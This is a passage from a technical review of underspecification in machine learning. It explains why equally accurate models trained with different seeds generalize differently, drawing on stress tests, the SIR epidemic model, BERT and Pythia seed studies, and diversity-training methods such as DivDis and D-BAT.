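4. Check whether the copies' results vary widely, whether held-out accuracy fails to predict them, and whether the differences are systematic and not just sampling noise.

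Some stress tests compare accuracy across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others use data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as blurred photographs. A third kind changes one detail of an input, such as "man" to "woman", and measures how the output changes. The protocol measures variation between copies, since structural conflict would harm all of them alike. D'Amour and colleagues describe the method as conservative, because a few seeds sample only a small part of F*.

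### Two epidemics with the same beginning

Underspecification doesn't require a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues also demonstrate it with the SIR model of an epidemic, which has only two unknown numbers. The model divides a population of size N into S susceptible, I infected and R recovered people. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β·(I/N)·S − I/D,

where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)·I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference.

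For example, suppose infections in a city of one million grow by about 10% a day from a single case. Both a long illness that spreads slowly and a short illness that spreads quickly fit this growth rate.

| | Long illness | Short illness |
|---|---|---|
| D | 20 days | 1 day |
| β | 0.15 per day | 1.1 per day |
| β − 1/D | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1 | 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 |
| Infected on day 40 | about 55 | about 54 |
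| Infected at the peak | about 300,000 | about 4,300 |
| Infected at some point | 94% of the city | 18% of the city |

The forecasts diverge as fewer people remain susceptible. Infections stop rising when β·S/N falls to 1/D, which happens when the susceptible share, S/N, reaches 1/(βD). For the long illness, βD is 3, so infections rise until only a third of the city is still susceptible. For the short illness, βD is 1.1, so infections stop rising while 91% are still susceptible.

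D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so the true rule was among the candidates. Gradient descent still returned widely different forecasts depending on its starting value of D. More case counts from the early weeks would not have helped. Epidemiologists can resolve the ambiguity with a different kind of information, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus, because once D is known, the growth rate determines β.

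The same difficulty arises when a model has more adjustable weights than training examples. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. Two networks with different random first layers have nearly the same error on ordinary data, but a small shift of the inputs, chosen to raise one network's error, can triple that error and leave the other's almost unchanged.

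### Genes, photographs and patients

D'Amour and colleagues found a real case of the two-feature problem in genetics. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the weighted effects of many DNA variants. Variants often come in clusters whose members almost always occur together, and scores usually include one variant from each cluster. They predicted fluid pressure inside the eye from 129 clusters, using data on 82,309 British people. They built 1,000 predictors, one using variants chosen by a standard tool and 999 using a randomly chosen variant from each cluster.

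All 1,000 predictors performed similarly on other British people, but their accuracy varied far more on 14,898 people whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, where 1 means the predictors ranked in the same order in both groups and 0 means no relation. The predictor that the standard tool chose did slightly better than the random ones in the British group and no better in the non-British group.

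The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On held-out ImageNet photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. When the researchers pixelated the photographs heavily, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The size of the increase depended on the kind of damage, and for brightened photographs the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the damaged ones.

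A larger classifier pretrained on far more data (300 million images) was more accurate, but its copies still generalized differently. Thirty copies averaged 86.2% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On photographs with altered contrast, they averaged 46.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

The medical tests used models designed for real clinics. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina performed similarly on pictures from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on a camera type absent from training. The new camera supplied only 287 pictures, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test indicated that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). The probabilities assigned by two of the copies were also about equally reliable for the familiar cameras but clearly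 differed in reliability for the new one. The evidence from a skin-condition classifier was weaker, because its copies varied more on some skin types but sampling noise could account for most of that.

Another experiment used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors order most routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones when they are worried about a patient, so the timing of a test helps predict risk. A model that relies on timing may fail in a hospital with a different routine. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests irrelevant to the diagnosis, the 15 networks they had trained became less accurate and differed more from one another. Two networks that differed only in their random seeds each changed many of their decisions in response to the altered records, mostly for different cases.

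Removing the time stamp and retraining did not reduce accuracy on the original test data. This agrees with D'Amour and colleagues' view that underspecification, unlike structural conflict, can be corrected without reducing held-out performance. But the network could still recover the time of day from the remaining data with 85% accuracy, so deleting a spurious feature from the records may not remove the cue.

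They also looked for gender stereotypes in BERT. They trained five BERT models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times per task, which gave 100 copies for each task. In the first task, rating how similar two sentences are, they compared, for example, "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". They then measured how strongly each copy's gender associations correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies, while test scores stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. In the second task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. A network could therefore do either task well without relying heavily on the stereotype.

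Copies fine-tuned from the same BERT model tended to resemble each other, especially on pronouns, so the seed used in the original training, or pretraining, still affected them after fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues had started every copy from the same pretrained weights, so their experiment could not show this effect. D'Amour and colleagues repeated that experiment with their five BERT models and found that the pretraining seed mattered there too. Results on different language stress tests were mostly weakly correlated. For example, a copy that handled negation well was not especially likely to handle swapped subjects well, so choosing a copy by one test does little to resolve the other ambiguities.

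### Pretraining seeds in language models

Today's chatbots descend from models that predict the next word, unlike BERT, which fills in or classifies text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) examined 50 pretraining runs of next-word models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined both the initial weights and how the training text was shuffled and divided into batches.

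Most of the results point to stability. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and passed through similar stages of learning. The only two outliers were runs at the largest size, and both had shown sudden spikes in training error. The usefulness of the models' internal representations for tasks such as identifying parts of speech also developed similarly across seeds.

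Their individual answers agreed less well. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical answers. At the end of training it was about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models agree on 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5% of the questions. These are small models that get many questions wrong, so some of the disagreement may come from guessing, which makes it weaker evidence than the HANS results that the models learned different rules.

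Larger fine-tuned models with similar accuracy can also give different answers. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained five copies of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on each of 13 tasks. On a set of yes/no reading questions, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.24 points, but two copies gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. These were all ordinary held-out questions, so the results are little evidence of how the models behave off-distribution.

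In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) used a synthetic task to test more directly whether pretraining seeds lead to different rules. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 real cities, typically giving the distance between two cities identified only by code numbers. The models never saw the cities' coordinates, so they had to form something like a map to predict such statements well.

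Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, which was to state the angle between two lines, each joining two of four given cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test examples mixed the two groups. A model could fit the fine-tuning data with one map of the whole world or with two separate maps that it had never aligned. But the pretraining statements connected cities across the groups, so every model had received the information needed to form a single map.

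The models' final pretraining errors all lay within a 5% band. On new angles within one group, the median model was right 89% of the time, counting answers within 10 degrees as correct. On mixed groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Always giving the most common angle would score 10%, and models whose pretraining had kept the two groups apart reached at most 20%. By that standard, 216 of the 278 models showed no real ability to combine the groups, and only 15 scored 30% or more. These figures somewhat overstate accuracy because they are each model's best result at any point in fine-tuning.

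Pretraining error did not reliably predict which models were good. Of the 27 models with the lowest error, only two were among the best 15, about as many as a random choice would give. The pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed, and explained 74% of the variation in an experiment on 43 randomly chosen models. When Yang and Park combined the initial weights of one run with the data order of another, neither the weights nor the order alone predicted the result, so they could not simply reuse the starting weights from a good run.

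They attribute the differences to the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers into which a network converts each city. Several experiments support this. Supplying representations based on the cities' true coordinates throughout training raised accuracy on mixed groups from 17% to 90%. Supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 17%, so the gain came from the correct geometry.

They also trained two poor models to reproduce the internal representations of a good one, which raised their scores to 28% and 27%. Training them to reproduce the good model's predictions on pretraining text did not improve their scores, although it made the models' predictions more alike. This control is important for underspecification because it means that two models can give nearly the same answers on familiar text and still differ in what they can learn next.

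Another experiment revealed part of this difference. Ordinary fine-tuning can distort poor representations until they fit the training examples. When Yang and Park penalized changes to the representations, many poor models could no longer learn even the within-group task, and within-group accuracy ranged from 10% to 86%. The correlation between within-group and mixed-group accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.67. A designer with no mixed-group examples could use this method to identify some of the weaker models, but could not be sure of finding a good one.

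The city task is artificial, and Yang and Park found no measure of a representation that reliably predicts which models will generalize. But they repeated part of the work on the PolyPythias models with 160 million and 410 million weights. The models learned where invented people lived and which country each city was in, then had to name the country for people they had never been asked that question about. The ten seeds scored between 21% and 32% at the smaller size and between 30% and 54% at the larger. At the smaller size, copying a strong model's representation raised the weakest seed from 22% to 40%, compared with 26% for a control that used its own original representation. Pretraining runs that look similar on standard tests can therefore differ when they have to combine facts in a new way. Yang and Park leave open whether this holds at much larger scales.

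### When test accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

A large body of evidence seems to show that equally accurate models generalize about equally well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, on pairs of in-distribution and off-distribution test sets. In many cases, when one accuracy was plotted against the other, the models lay almost exactly on a line. In-distribution accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in off-distribution accuracy for 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of the benchmark, and 98.4% for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years. Changing the training time, the settings or the amount of data moved a model along the line but not off it.

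The line appears when accuracy is converted to a scale that stretches the ends, written Φ⁻¹, on which 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which this relation holds. There are two classes, each forming a round cloud of points. In the new data the distance between the clouds shrinks by a factor α, their width grows by a factor γ, and their centres also move in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the two accuracies then satisfy approximately

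Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier that scores 95% on the old data scores about 87.5% on the new. The random movement hardly matters when there are many features, because a random direction is then nearly perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses.

That argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to the classifiers. Miller and colleagues note that the line can break down if an adversary chooses the direction of the shift after seeing the models. A shift that separates a spurious feature from the intended one can have a similar effect without an adversary. For example, moving from cloudy to sunny photographs changes the feature that a brightness classifier uses but barely affects a classifier that recognizes tanks.

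The exceptions they report fit this account. In the Camelyon17 dataset, a network must detect tumours in tissue images, and the off-distribution images come from a hospital absent from training. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. On another dataset, some kinds of image noise also broke the linear relation between in-distribution and off-distribution accuracy.

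Miller and colleagues compared models across a wide range of accuracy, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly the same accuracy, so their findings can both be true. A model with 95% held-out accuracy may usually beat one with 80% on new data, even though held-out accuracy can't show which of two 95% models will do better. How much this limitation matters depends on the new data. New photographs collected the same way as the old ones keep most of the spurious features, so they are a poor test of whether a model relies on those features.

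In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found that higher in-distribution accuracy sometimes accompanied lower out-of-distribution accuracy. They plot in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical, and distinguish several patterns. A rising line indicates a mild shift. A vertical line, where models score equally on familiar data but differently on new data, indicates underspecification. A falling line indicates what they call misspecification, which corresponds to structural conflict. An earlier large study had reported no falling lines.

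To look for a trade-off between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy at a new hospital, Teney and colleagues returned to Camelyon17. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every pretrained network, longer training slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The trade-off was much clearer in a further set of classifiers, trained with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. It was no longer visible when the researchers plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and mixed all the pretrained networks together. Those points formed a vertical line, meaning that the classifiers had similar in-distribution accuracy but differed in accuracy at the new hospital.

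They also found inverse relations to varying degrees on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, without using the penalty. A case that looks like pure underspecification can therefore contain some structural conflict. This affects any method that searches for the intended rule among the most accurate predictors. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels about ten points better than shape does, so a method that keeps only rules within five points of the best score would discard the intended rule, shape, before asking anyone about it.

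### What an ensemble of seeds reveals

A system could also run several of the copies trained in these experiments and ask for help when their predictions disagree. Results from D'Amour and colleagues give this idea some support. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but on 51% of those in ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The two copies disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object, so the choice of objects explains only a small part of the increase. Earlier work that D'Amour and colleagues cite also found that averaging many such copies helps detect unfamiliar inputs and reduce misplaced confidence.

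Asking a person about every disagreement would mean having them label half of the ObjectNet photographs and one in six ordinary ones. Many of those cases are probably just hard to classify. McCoy and colleagues found eight MNLI examples that exactly half of their 100 copies got right, and suggest that such examples lie close to a boundary that all the copies place in roughly the same position. A question about one of these examples would be the kind Yudkowsky warned about. The answer would refine the boundary but might not help show which idea the copies had learned.

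Disagreement within the committee also fails to reveal mistakes that its members share. The ResNet-50 copies averaged 25.9% accuracy on ObjectNet, yet any two agreed on about 49% of the photographs. Two copies can both have been right on at most 25.9% of the photographs, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%. The larger classifier was twice as accurate, but the same calculation gives almost the same minimum share of joint mistakes. On almost all passive sentences, a committee of all 100 BERT copies would have agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

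Adding members helps only if some of them learn something better. In Yang and Park's experiment, 15 of 278 pretraining runs scored at least 30% on mixed groups, so ten runs chosen at random would include none of those 15 about 57% of the time. Fine-tuning one pretrained model ten times takes much less compute but produces even less variety, because most of the variation came from pretraining.

Averaging the members' answers also does not reliably recover the best rule among them. Averaging ResNet-50 copies improved accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where every copy was already a good predictor, but on heavily pixelated ones the average of all 50 never matched the best single copy. D'Amour and colleagues recommend using further requirements from the application to select a predictor, so someone has to know what to test.

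They expect that varying more of the training procedure, such as the optimization method and weight initialization, would uncover more of F*. But ordinary training does not push a new copy to learn a rule that the existing copies lack, so researchers began to reward models during training for disagreeing on unlabelled data.

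## Training networks to disagree and then asking for labels, 2021 to 2023

Networks trained from different random seeds learn different rules when several rules are equally easy to learn. Shah and colleagues built a synthetic dataset with many equally simple features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on a small sample scored about 75% each, but they relied on different features, so an ensemble of ten improved accuracy by about 20%. In another dataset, they combined slightly harder features with a much easier one that was right only 75% of the time. Every network relied on the easy feature and made the same mistakes, so an ensemble of ten still scored 75%.

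Starting a network close to a harder rule doesn't reliably help either. Scimeca and colleagues took networks that already classified pictures by size, shape or orientation, changed their weights by a random amount, and retrained them on pictures in which every property indicated the same label. The larger the change, the more the retrained networks relied on colour. Networks that started near a colour rule went back to using colour even after large changes.

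To estimate each property's complexity, they looked for the smallest network that could memorize the labels it gives. Colour took about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They drew on a theory in which the probability that randomly chosen weights implement a rule is at most about 2 to the power (−aK + b), where K is the length of the rule's shortest description and a and b are constants. If a is 1, this upper bound is about a million times lower for a rule that takes 20 more bits to describe. Retraining with a few more seeds is therefore very unlikely to find the more complex rule, so the methods of 2021 and 2022 changed the training objective.

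### Penalizing aligned gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many models at once and penalized them for being sensitive to the same parts of the input. They measured sensitivity with the input gradient, a list of how much a model's score for its top answer would change if each input number rose slightly. To compare two models on an example, they multiplied the matching entries of the two gradients and added up the products. The training objective was

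Σᵢ (error of model i) + λ · Σ (gradient of model i · gradient of model j),

where the second sum covers every pair of models and every training example, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the two-feature example, a model that outputs x1 has the gradient (1, 0), and one that outputs x2 has (0, 1). The dot product of these gradients is 1·0 + 0·1 = 0, while two copies of x1 give 1·1 + 0·0 = 1. Both pairs fit the training data perfectly, so the penalty favours the pair that uses different features. The method needs no data beyond the labelled source set. The models agree on the training examples, but their different gradients make their answers diverge on inputs further away.

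The main test used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph from CIFAR-10. In training, any one of the four was enough to determine the label. At test time, the researchers randomized three of them and checked whether any model in the set could classify the collage from the fourth. The table gives the best model's accuracy on each test, where guessing scores 50%.

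| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with only this part informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 models, different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 models, gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 96 models, gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

All 32 ordinary models used only the digit. With the penalty, different models specialized in different parts, but it took many models to make much progress on the photograph.

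Gains on more realistic pictures were smaller. In one dataset, the task is to identify which of six activities a photograph shows. Each activity appears in one kind of place in training and another in testing, such as climbing on rock and then on ice. The best of 64 models scored 67.1% with the penalty and 64.9% without it. Teney and colleagues chose the best model using the test labels, so these figures show what a perfect choice would achieve. They consider this a fair way to judge the training stage, because it's impossible to tell from the training data alone whether the task is to recognize activities or places. They propose using extra information afterwards to choose a model, such as a small labelled off-distribution set or an expert's inspection.

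Gradients are an imperfect measure of whether two models use different rules, because models that read different pixels of the same digit can have a gradient product of zero and still apply the same rule. This is roughly what happened when Teney and colleagues trained models one after another. Each new model used another pixel of the digit, and none used a different picture in the collage. Training the models in parallel worked much better, but when Lee and colleagues later reimplemented the method on collages with twice the width and height, even 16 models trained in parallel used only the digit.

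### Diversify and Disambiguate

Comparing models' answers avoids this problem, but it requires inputs on which the rules give different answers. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (DivDis) takes these inputs from unlabelled target data. Lee and colleagues released the method in 2022 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. KWIK learning assumes a short list of candidate rules is given, whereas DivDis is designed to produce one by training.

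DivDis uses a single network with several output layers, or heads. The heads share all the earlier layers, which turn a picture into a list of features, and each head turns those features into its own answer. The experiments mostly used two heads. Each training step takes a batch of labelled source pictures and a batch of unlabelled target pictures, which roughly doubles the cost of an ordinary step. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of three terms:

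Σᵢ L_source(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ · Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ).

1. L_source is the usual classification error of head fᵢ on the labelled source pictures. It keeps every head among the rules that fit.
2. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the target pictures, summed over pairs of heads. It measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's, and is zero when the answers are statistically independent.
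3. L_reg compares the proportions in which a head gives each answer on the target pictures with proportions the designers expect, such as those in the source data.

In a demonstration with points on a plane, the source data covered two opposite quadrants and the target data covered all four. Two heads first learned nearly the same boundary between the classes, then diverged until one used the horizontal position and the other the vertical. Lee and colleagues describe the mutual-information term as "a repulsive force in function space". Twenty heads, each limited to a straight boundary, together covered the range of straight lines that fit the source data.

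### Identical, opposite and independent heads

The paper's running example, with cows on grass and camels on sand in the source data, shows what the second term rewards. Suppose the target data contain cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand in equal numbers. One head reads the animal, and the other reads the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. The mutual information of their answers a and b is

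Σ p(a,b) · ln[ p(a,b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ],

where p(a,b) is the share of target pictures that get that pair of answers, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head separately. Each head answers "cow" half the time, so p(a)·p(b) is always 1/4. The table compares this pair with two identical heads and with two that always give opposite answers.

| Answers of the two heads | Animal and background | Identical | Opposite |
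|---|---|---|---|
| cow, cow | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| cow, camel | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| camel, cow | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| camel, camel | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

For the animal and background heads, every term is zero because ln(1/4 ÷ 1/4) = ln 1 = 0. For identical heads, the sum is 2 × 1/2 × ln(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = ln 2. Opposite heads give the same total because one head's answer determines the other's.

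Lee and colleagues preferred independence to plain disagreement because rewarding disagreement alone would favour a head that identifies the animal and then reverses its answer on target pictures. Such a head has learned nothing about backgrounds, yet it disagrees with the animal head on all four kinds of target picture, while the background head disagrees on only two. The source labels discourage this reversal, since a cow on grass must be labelled "cow", but a network that can distinguish source pictures from target pictures could fit those labels and still reverse its answers on the target set.

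Independence is a strict condition when the groups are equal in size. Suppose one head classifies pictures by animal, and the second classifies cows on grass and camels on sand correctly, as the source labels require. Let u be the share of cows on sand that the second head calls cows, and v the share of camels on grass that it calls cows. It answers "cow" for (1 + u)/2 of the cows and v/2 of the camels. Independence requires these shares to be equal, so 1 + u = v. Since u and v must lie between 0 and 1, u must be 0 and v must be 1, which means the second head classifies every picture by its background.

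Another pair of heads disagrees on the same two kinds of picture as the animal and background heads. One head could answer "cow" only for a cow on grass, and the other for anything with a cow or grass in it. These are the AND and OR rules of the two-feature example. Their mutual information is about 0.085, which gives a small but nonzero penalty. If the designers expect half the answers to be "cow", the third term, L_reg, adds about 0.13 for each head, because one answers "cow" a quarter of the time and the other three quarters.

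The third term, L_reg, mainly prevents a worse solution, in which a head fits the source data but predicts the same label for every target image. A constant prediction carries no information about another head's predictions, so the mutual information is zero. With an expected balance of one half, L_reg is ln 2 for such a head. Leaving this term out reduced worst-group accuracy from 82.4% to 77.5% on one dataset and made almost no difference on some others. The expected balance didn't have to be accurate, as a value of 0.1 still gave a worst-group accuracy close to 80% on Waterbirds.

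### Choosing a head

The training stage produces candidates without indicating which one the designers meant. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose.

Active querying ranks the target pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ, has a person label the top few, and keeps the head with the most correct predictions on them. If one head relies on the animal and the other on the background, the top pictures would be cows on sand and camels on grass, and one correct label for any of these would be enough to choose between the heads.

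Random querying uses labels for target pictures chosen at random. The choice doesn't depend on the heads, so people can label the pictures before training, but any label for a picture on which the heads agree is wasted. With four equally common groups, the heads agree on half the pictures, so the chance that five random labels all fail to separate the heads is 1 in 32.

Choosing between heads by inspection needs no target labels. Grad-CAM highlights the regions of a picture that most affect a head's answer. If one head's highlights fall on the cow and the other's on the grass, a person can choose between them by looking at a single source picture, even though both heads classify it correctly. A program could make the comparison automatically by using existing outlines of the objects in the picture. This method works best when the competing features occupy different places, and a map of regions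 might not separate an object's colour from its shape.

In all three cases, the person supplies information missing from the source labels. The question is also easier to answer than one about a composed input, because the picture is a real example from the target data.

### D-BAT and the case for plain disagreement

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method at the same time. *Agree to Disagree* presents D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), which trains separate networks one after another. For a yes/no task, the method has two steps.

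1. Train a network h₁ on the source data in the ordinary way, then leave it unchanged.
2. Train a network h₂ to fit the same source data, with an added penalty for agreeing with h₁ on unlabelled data from elsewhere.

For each unlabelled input, the penalty is

−ln[ p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0) ],

multiplied by a weight α, where p₁(1) is the probability that h₁ gives to the answer 1, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both are 90% sure of "cow", this is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If h₂ is instead 90% sure of "camel", it is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

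The penalty is based on a limit on how wrong h₁ can be on the target data. If some rule fits both the source and target data, it is among the rules that fit the source data, so h₁'s error on the target data can't exceed its largest possible disagreement with any of those rules. Training h₂ to disagree with h₁ as much as possible estimates this maximum. A large disagreement means h₁ could be badly wrong, but a small one is reassuring only if training found the rule that disagrees most.

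Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the method works in the two-feature example. Suppose h₁ copies x1 and the unlabelled data contain only (0,1) and (1,0). To disagree with h₁ on both, h₂ must answer 1 for (0,1) and 0 for (1,0), so it copies x2. The proof depends on h₁ having learned a single feature. If h₁ had learned AND, which answers 0 for both inputs, the same penalty would lead h₂ to OR, and neither network would have the intended rule. When one feature is much easier to learn than the other, simplicity bias makes h₁ more likely to learn that feature alone.

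They also tried training both networks together, but found it less stable. In their two-dimensional example, joint training produced two fairly simple rules, but both were more complex than those from sequential training, and it missed the simplest rule. They wanted to keep that rule as a candidate because nobody knows in advance whether it is spurious.

D-BAT maximizes disagreement directly, and Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information, which DivDis minimizes, is the wrong measure. Their counterexample uses target data in which the two features always conflict, such as only cows on sand and camels on grass. The animal and background rules then give opposite answers on every image, so their mutual information is at its maximum, ln 2, and DivDis would treat them as no more diverse than two identical heads. In their test with straight boundaries, minimizing mutual information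 selected a diagonal line mixing the two features, while maximizing disagreement selected the line using the other feature.

The calculation is right, but the demonstration in the DivDis paper used target data covering all four quadrants, where the same two rules have zero mutual information. Plain disagreement has the opposite weakness, because when many target inputs resemble the source data, h₁ may be right about most of them and pressure to disagree can push h₂ into errors. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this and use a smaller α in such cases. The better measure therefore depends on the mixture of target data, as later experiments confirmed.

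### Results on completely correlated data

DivDis succeeded most clearly when the spurious and intended features were perfectly correlated in the source data. Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions from Waterbirds, so that every training picture showed a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. The unlabelled target pictures came from the original validation set, which includes all four combinations of bird and background. With two heads and 16 labels, DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two.

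Using labels to choose the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from training the heads to differ, since labels can't be used to select a rule that no member has learned. The gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues reached 33.4% in the same test, but with only two models, and they had needed many more in their own experiments.

DivDis also did better with 4 target labels than two other methods did with 128. The tests used Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, both altered to have complete correlation. One of the other methods added the labelled examples to ordinary training, and the other used them to retrain the last layer of an ordinary network. DivDis had some advantage because it also used the unlabelled target pictures. Even so, the result suggests that choosing between two rules a network has already learned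 takes far fewer labels than teaching it a new one.

On the stacked digits and vehicles, where standard training had scored 50%, DivDis scored over 75%. One actively chosen label was enough to select the better head, as were about 32 randomly chosen ones. DivDis found the right feature but learned it imperfectly, and its accuracy fell short of the 95.4% that a network trained on the vehicle photographs alone had reached in earlier experiments by Shah and colleagues.

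Results varied with the pair of features. In four tests on CelebA, Lee and colleagues used one facial attribute as the label and made another perfectly correlated with it in the source data. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues, trains on whichever group has the highest error.

| Label / accompanying attribute | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
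|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open / lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive / smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair / high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup / big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |

In the test on wavy hair, DivDis did worse than standard training. The standard model had apparently learned a fairly good rule, and training two heads to disagree may have moved both away from it.

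DivDis also worked on text. In a version of MultiNLI (the sentence-pair data also called MNLI), negation words such as "never" perfectly indicated one of the answers. DivDis reached 71.5% worst-group accuracy on it, against 22.8% for standard training and 40.5% for the best competing method.

DivDis did worse with more than two competing rules. On the original four-part collages, DivDis with four heads scored 99.4% on the digit, 75.1% on the house number and 66.1% on the clothing, but only 53.4% on the photograph. It had not really learned the photograph rule, so a person's label could not have selected that rule. It still did roughly as well as 16 separate models with the gradient penalty while using far fewer weights, and it worked on the larger collages where that penalty had failed.

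D-BAT gave similar results on completely correlated data. Its tests included coloured digits in which each digit always had its own colour, and digits stacked on pictures of clothing or vehicles. The researchers compared using unlabelled data from the test distribution with using other unlabelled data, such as digits stacked on frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks.

| | Standard training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
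|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

For the coloured digits and vehicles, most of D-BAT's gain disappeared when the unlabelled pictures showed different objects. The digit version of this test used only five of the ten digits, on which standard training scored 27.1%. Pagliardini and colleagues chose the better of the two networks by its accuracy on a labelled validation set in which the spurious feature was random. The results therefore show that D-BAT can find the intended rule, but they don't show how few labels are needed to identify it.

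### Hospitals, faces and chest X-rays

Results on real datasets were more mixed. On Camelyon17, where a network has to detect tumours in images from an unfamiliar hospital, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images. DivDis trained on 455,954 labelled images, plus unlabelled images from a hospital that supplied none of the labelled ones. D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with unlabelled images from another hospital, compared with 80.3% for standard training. On Office-Home, which shows 65 kinds of everyday object in different visual styles, D-BAT hardly improved on standard training (51.1% against 50.4%).

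DivDis also did poorly on the ordinary version of CelebA, which contains some exceptions to the spurious correlation. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice, a method that trains one network and then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Just Train Twice reached 81.1% only when its settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy, which requires a group label for each validation picture. When the settings were chosen by average accuracy, it fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

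| | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | Waterbirds, tuned on average accuracy | CelebA, tuned with group labels | CelebA, tuned on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

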